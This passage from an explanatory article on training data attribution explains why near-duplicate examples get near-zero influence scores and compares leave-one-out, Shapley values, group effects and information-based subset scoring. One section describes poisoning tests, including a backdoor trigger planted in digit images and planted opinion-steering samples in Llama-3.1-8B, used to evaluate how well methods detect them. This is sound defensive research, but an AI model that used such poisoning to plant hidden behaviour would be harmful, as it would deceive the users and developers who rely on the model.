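The same models can be reused to score training examples for every prediction. Ilyas and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images without training more networks. They then removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The rank correlation between the summed weights of the removed images and the actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. The largest networks they used were ResNet-18s, which are small by current standards. Meeus and colleagues applied the same principle to a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters in their 1,000 training runs, but each run only fine-tuned it on about 750 short records.

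### The Shapley value

Datamodels require someone to choose what fraction of the data to keep, and a copy's score depends heavily on the choice. The Shapley value, applied to the whole training set instead of a single batch, avoids this by averaging over training sets of every size. It is the average change in the output when an example joins, taken over all the orders in which the $n$ examples could join an empty training set:

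$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output of a model trained on the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the examples in $S$ have joined before $i$.

In the running example, a copy is equally likely to be the first, second, third, fourth or fifth to join, so its Shapley value is

$$\tfrac15\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{30}\big)=\tfrac16\approx0.167.$$

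This is exactly a fifth of the group effect, because Shapley values add up to the total effect and identical examples have equal values. The Shapley value is also the average of the subset-retraining effect over all kept fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose each example joins the training set at a random time during an hour. When one joins after 20 minutes, each of the others is already present with probability one third.

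The next table compares the average effect of one copy under the different methods.

| Copies | Leave-one-out | Half of the data kept | A tenth kept | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.036 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Keeping half of the data helps much less with a large cluster. With 100 copies, about 50 remain in a typical subset, so they still mask one another almost completely. In this model, keeping a fraction $q$ raises the score of a copy in a large cluster by a factor of about $1/q^2$, or 4 when half of the data remain. Keeping a tenth raises it by a factor of 100, but makes the scores in small clusters too high. For example, the scores of the five copies would sum to 1.90, more than twice their group effect.

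Shapley values make duplicates' scores add up to the right total, but they don't necessarily fix the ranking. In the earlier example with nine copies and a unique example, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the nine correctly sum to 0.9. Each copy still ranks below the unique example, which has a value of 0.5.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes too many training runs to be practical. Adding 50,000 examples in just one random order, and retraining after each, takes 50,000 runs, and a reliable average requires many orders. The method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues needs only one run, but it doesn't measure what a model would have learned from fewer copies of an example.

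### How duplicates defeat selection by Shapley value

Engineers also use Shapley values to decide which data to keep, and duplicates can cause mistakes in both directions. In the earlier example, the training set has five copies of the input $(1,0)$ and one lone example, $(0,1)$, and the test input is $(1,\,0.2)$. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.167, and the lone example has 0.1. An engineer who keeps the five highest-valued examples keeps all five copies, and the model predicts 0.833. Replacing one copy with the lone example would raise the prediction to 0.9. The fifth copy adds only 0.033 to the other four, but its Shapley value also includes the cases where it is added before the other copies.

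With 100 copies, the error is the opposite. Each copy has a value of only 0.0099, so an engineer who discards the 100 lowest-valued examples removes the whole cluster and keeps the lone example, which lowers the prediction from 1.09 to 0.1.

In both cases the values are correct, and the mistake is treating them as independent. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, a 2024 paper cited by Hu and colleagues, found that the success of Shapley-based selection depends on how the model's performance varies with the training set. To avoid choosing redundant examples, a selection rule has to update its scores after each choice, as Heo and colleagues' interaction rule does.

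### Grouping near-duplicates first

An analyst who can find the clusters in advance doesn't need this averaging. Retraining with one whole cluster removed at a time gives each group effect directly, which is 0.833 for the five copies. This takes one training run per cluster (more if the results are noisy) instead of one per example. If the model is simple enough, a Newton step for the whole cluster is an alternative that takes less compute.

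The result depends on how the method combines the scores within a cluster. *SCARV* pools the scores of similar examples to make rankings more reproducible. It starts with an existing score, such as each example's loss or a TracIn-style score, and rescales it to between 0 and 1 for each training run. It then adds a small bonus for examples far from their nearest neighbours and moves the scores within each cluster towards a common value. The final score is the median over several runs, usually five.

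This kind of pooling cannot undo masking, because averaging five influence scores of 0.028 still gives 0.028, and the bonus for being far from other examples favours unique examples over copies. *SCARV* is instead designed to stop two similar examples from swapping places in the ranking when only the random seed changes.

Most of the improvement in the consistency of rankings comes from averaging over runs. In tests with artificial duplicates, the average rank correlation between repeated rankings was 0.788 for the original scores, 0.786 with pooling alone, 0.890 with the full method, and 0.947 with a simple mean over runs. Pooling helped mainly when only one or two runs were available. It also brought a small improvement over the median on a dataset of naturally similar questions from Quora. The largest model tested was DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, for which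 the full method raised the correlation from 0.893 to 0.943. The main drawback is that the model must be trained repeatedly.

The experiments also show that clusters are hard to find and check. On the Quora questions, one measure of text similarity put 2.6% of the training examples in clusters, while another put 6.5% in clusters. The rankings could also remain stable when the researchers assigned examples to clusters at random, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the clusters are right. Bad clusters matter much more when estimating a group effect, because a few missed copies may be enough to preserve the prediction.

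### Scoring whole subsets

Tailor and colleagues score a set of examples by how much uncertainty about a prediction would return without it. They call this the information loss:

$$\text{loss}(S)=\mathcal H(f_*\mid D\setminus S)-\mathcal H(f_*\mid D),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $f_*$ is the model's output for the test input, and $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary trained network gives one definite output, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a variance for each prediction. Two inputs count as similar in this model if the gradients of the network's output are similar. The information loss is then half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance without $S$ and the variance with it.

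In the running example, suppose the variance before training and the noise variance are both 1. After training on $m$ copies, the variance is $1/(m+1)$. Removing one of five copies loses $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac65=0.091$ units of information, while removing all five loses $\tfrac12\ln6=0.896$. So single copies are masked here too, but the score for the whole set accounts for their overlap.

Information loss still leaves the problem of finding the right set, and like the effect of removing copies, it doesn't have diminishing returns. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with information gain, the uncertainty that a model would lose by training on $S$ alone. Information gain has diminishing returns, so a greedy search has the 63% guarantee. At each step, the search chooses the example that most reduces the remaining variance. In the running example, the first copy reduces it by 0.5, the second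 by 0.167 and the third by 0.083. A different example that reduces the variance by 0.2 would be chosen second, ahead of the second copy.

The resulting list contains one copy, followed by different examples. This is useful for explaining a prediction, because copies of the same article no longer fill the top of the list. Someone who needs every copy, for instance to delete them all, would have to search separately for examples similar to the listed one. The preference for variety also depends on the assumed noise. When the noise is very large, both criteria reduce to a sum of squared similarities, in which every copy counts in full.

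A more serious limitation is that the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the labels, so the two nearly identical photographs labelled "wolf" and "husky" would wrongly look redundant. For the same reason, the score cannot distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

The method requires no retraining. Tailor and colleagues compress each gradient by random projection, and a further approximation turns each step of the search into a similarity lookup. Vector databases perform such lookups quickly, but the researchers didn't build a full database version. They found the method competitive with existing ones in three kinds of test: removing top-ranked sets and retraining, looking for examples planted in an attack, and choosing small training sets. Their illustrations use a ResNet-9, the type of small image classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

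## Is a near-zero score a mistake?

The complaint that attribution methods miss near-duplicates is an argument with three premises:

1. A cluster of near-duplicates produced the model's behaviour.
2. An attribution method should identify the examples that produced a behaviour.
3. The method gave every member of the cluster a score near zero.

The conclusion is that the method failed. Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, but the other two can also be false.

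### Did the cluster produce the behaviour?

The examples that state a fact aren't necessarily the ones the model learned it from. Establishing the first premise therefore requires removing the whole cluster, retraining, and checking that the behaviour disappears.

Sindlinger and colleagues built this check into their test of influence functions. They trained a language model on Wikipedia, and it answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text reasonably supported. They then removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that named only one. A second model, trained on what remained, failed on only 261 of the facts that the first got right. Unless the filter missed other statements of the remaining 400 or so, the removed sentences weren't needed to learn them, and low scores for those sentences would have been correct.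 Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested influence functions only on the 261 facts that the second model got wrong.

The third premise holds for influence functions but not for TracIn, which gives each of five copies a fifth of the credit. A near-zero score can also come from a saturated gradient, in which case it may be wrong even as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

### The defence and the reply

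The defence of a near-zero score is that it correctly estimates what would change if only that example were removed. In the five-copy model, the correct value is 0.033. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from recent work on attribution that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to estimate it.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care about this quantity. Someone deciding whether to delete an example needs to know whether deleting it would change the model by more than the usual difference between two training runs. The paper therefore defines influence through a hypothesis test. In principle, an analyst trains many models with the example and many without it, then measures how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. If they look alike, the example counts as uninfluential.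 A masked copy gets this result, which is reasonable if the decision concerns that copy alone. The definition also covers sets of examples, so an analyst could test the whole cluster.

But people seldom care about one copy alone. Heo and colleagues observe that most applications, including data selection and data valuation, are ultimately about groups of examples. Hu and colleagues give the examples of tracing a bias to data about a demographic group and dividing credit among crowdworkers. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a model repeats a false claim is looking for the articles that made the claim, and a list that omits all of them doesn't help, even if each score is accurate.

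A near-zero score correctly describes what one copy adds to the others, but it is a mistake to treat a list of such scores as a list of the model's sources. A similar problem arises in law when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. Putting out one fire wouldn't have saved the house, but it would be absurd to conclude that fire didn't destroy it.

### Is leave-one-out a good standard?

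K and Søgaard go further and argue that researchers shouldn't judge attribution methods for neural networks by leave-one-out effects. Their first objection is masking, which they illustrate with the paired triangles described earlier. Their second is that leave-one-out effects are unstable. For networks trained on the same handwritten digits from different starting values, the average rank correlation between these effects was only 0.037.

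They then averaged each method's scores over 20 networks and compared two such averages. The next table gives the rank correlations on the digits when both the starting values and the data order differed.

| Score | Two single networks | Two averages of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence function | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, exact loss changes | 0.485 | 0.709 |
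| TracInCP | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.604 | 0.749 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.896 | 0.991 |

Averaging barely helped the leave-one-out ranking. The higher figure of 0.595 given earlier is a linear correlation, which a few large effects can dominate. But stability alone doesn't make a score right, since ranking the images by file size would also give the same list every time.

K and Søgaard used small networks and datasets. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) studied the question in more detail. They measured leave-one-out effects for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets, then tested whether each effect differed from zero by more than the variation between runs. When runs began from different starting values, the average p-value was 0.331 for 150 training digits and 0.692 for 500 training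 images from CIFAR-10, so most effects were indistinguishable from noise. A few pairs had a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

Newer evidence from a language model shows that the measured effects of removing a single passage contain some signal as well as noise. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 1,024 training passages. The researchers removed 50 randomly chosen passages one at a time and repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. Within each seed, the runs with and without a passage shared the same starting values and data order. After averaging over the seeds, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.36 for one influence-function method and 0.40 for another. It would have been close to zero if the measured effects had been pure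 noise.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore recommends averaging leave-one-out effects over the randomness of training. Averaging deals with instability but not with masking, which occurs in the five-copy model even though its training has no randomness.

Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, which an average effect doesn't measure. In a small regression experiment, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* identifies a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A near-zero average effect therefore doesn't prove that an example had no effect.

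### Should an identical training example rank first?

If leave-one-out is a poor standard, researchers need another way to compare methods. In 2021, Hanawa and colleagues proposed checking whether a method ranks a training example first when the test example is an exact copy of it and the model gets that test example right.

K and Søgaard object that this need not be true. A training example far from the boundary between two classes may have little effect on the model's prediction for its own copy, while an example close to the boundary has a large effect. They argue that the test makes sense only if the model memorises all its training examples.

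The objection holds in a small regression with no duplicates in the training set. Suppose the model $y=\theta x$ has the penalty $\theta^2$ and two training points, $x=1$, $y=1$ and $x=3$, $y=3$. The fitted parameter is $10/11$. For a test input of $x=1$, removing the training point with the same input lowers the prediction by 0.009, but removing the other point lowers it by 0.409, 45 times as much.

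The test is also too easy for some methods. Gradient cosine always ranks an identical training example first or tied for first, whatever the model learned from it.

### The poisoning test

K and Søgaard instead propose planting the cause of a behaviour and checking whether a method finds it. They added a small visual trigger to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1. A network trained on this data can learn to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. They then added the trigger to 100 test images of 0 and compared the average score of the poisoned training images with those of clean 0s and clean 1s. They also ran the test on handwritten letters.

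With scores averaged over 20 networks, every method tested gave the poisoned digits the highest influence. On the letters, only the gradient cosine and the two versions of TracIn did. The gradient dot product failed there even though its averaged rankings were almost perfectly stable (rank correlation 0.981).

This test is closer to what people usually want to know, because the poisoned images caused the error together. Removing one of the 100 images would probably change little, so a method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly might fail the test. But comparing averages doesn't show whether a method finds every poisoned image. An attacker's trigger is also far more distinctive than an ordinary fact repeated in many articles.

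In a poisoning test on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, Panda and colleagues reliably detected training samples that they had planted to steer its opinions. Their algorithm avoids retraining by comparing gradient dot products for batches with and without the suspected examples during a single run. This gives only an upper limit on the effect over the whole run, so a masked copy could look influential at individual steps even though removing it would change nothing. Flagging such copies is useful for finding poison but departs from their own definition of influence.

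### What influence functions approximate

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions had been failing a test they were never suited to. In neural networks, the scores matched leave-one-out retraining poorly but closely matched a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Up to scaling, this is the effect of moving to the parameters

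$$\arg\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)-L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the model's output for example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two. The formula raises the loss on $z$ while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to what they were. Retraining from scratch can instead produce a quite different network, and further training can improve the fit to the remaining data for reasons unrelated to $z$.

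For one small network, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.04 with retraining and 0.92 with the new quantity. Across five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch and from 0.52 to 0.99 with the new quantity. Each comparison used only 20 removed examples and didn't average over many seeds, so noise may explain part of the poor match with retraining. The later GPT-2 experiment, which did average, found a moderate match.

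Adopting this quantity as the standard wouldn't remove masking. For one of the five copies, with the last term set equal to the original penalty, the expression to minimise is

$$5(\theta-\tfrac56)^2-(\theta-1)^2+(\theta-\tfrac56)^2.$$

The solution is $4/5$, the same value that retraining gives. The first term penalises any change in the predictions for the copies, so the copies hold the parameter in place here too.

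### Evaluation scores that assume additivity

Because single removals are so noisy, many researchers instead use the linear datamodeling score, which compares summed influence scores with the results of retraining on random subsets. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents to records of their experience, uses this measure because removing one record has a negligible effect compared with the variation between runs. The paper acknowledges that the measure assumes influence is approximately additive.

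Hu and colleagues question that assumption and call for measures that reflect how examples interact. In the earlier case of nine copies and one unique example, summed influence scores wrongly put the cluster below the unique example, while Shapley values give the cluster the correct total. Yet if each example has an even chance of being in a subset, both methods get a linear datamodeling score above 0.99, because random subsets almost never leave out every copy. A high score therefore shows that a method can predict the results of removing random data, but not that it credits a cluster correctly.

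### When a near-zero score is the right answer

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training data are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. For the five copies, five reasonable questions have very different answers:

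| Question | What to measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would deleting one copy change? | Leave-one-out effect | 0.033 |
| What did the copies contribute together? | Group effect | 0.833 |
| What is an equal share for each copy? | Shapley value | 0.167 |
| What would a sixth copy add? | Effect of adding it | 0.024 |
| Is the test example in the training set? | Search for matching examples | Yes, if the test example is $x=1$, $y=1$ |

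If a person asks a company to delete a record that has near-duplicates in the training set, a near-zero score correctly predicts that retraining without that record will change little. But the model may still have learned the person's information, since near-duplicates can make a model reproduce a record more accurately even as they lower its measured influence. To remove the information, the company would also have to find and delete the near-duplicates.

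When the goal is to find the source of a behaviour, a near-zero score is usually misleading, because the source is the whole cluster of near-duplicates. The score is useful only as a warning that deleting one document won't remove the behaviour. Even deleting many top-ranked documents may not be enough. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small language model less toxic, in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. They attribute the small reduction mainly to scoring whole documents when the relevant signal was in short passages, so redundancy may have played little part.

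**Paying contributors.** A near-zero score is a reasonable guide to what a buyer should pay for one more copy of an article that the training set already contains. It is an unfair measure of past contribution, because five publishers with one copy each would receive almost nothing for a prediction that depended on those copies. Shapley values distribute the full amount, but they divide it equally among identical copies, so a publisher whose article was copied four times without permission would receive only a fifth. They also reward a publisher for submitting the same article several times. Nobody can determine who deserves the money from an attribution score alone. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation even when everyone has good intentions.

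If one publisher owns the entire cluster, the group effect is the natural measure, but scores for single examples may not predict it well. When *GUDA* compared methods for crediting groups of CIFAR-10 images, the gradient-based ones did worse than simple visual similarity. Adding up scores by source does make them somewhat more reproducible. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic tables and found that grouping the training tasks by the process that generated them raised the stability of influence scores across training runs from 0.85 to 0.91.

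**Detecting test-set leakage.** A near-zero score is no evidence that the test set is clean, because a test example's near-duplicate in the training set is a leak whether or not it changed the model's answer. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of discarded computer hardware, shows how much the effect of a leak can vary. Putting near-duplicates of test images back into the training set raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on labels assigned by people, but by 3.0 points on labels assigned by a model. The second increase was larger because the classifier had memorised the label shared by each group of near-duplicates, even when that label was wrong. An analyst who saw only the results on human labels could easily have concluded that nothing had leaked. Searching directly for similar images would have found the duplicates in both cases.
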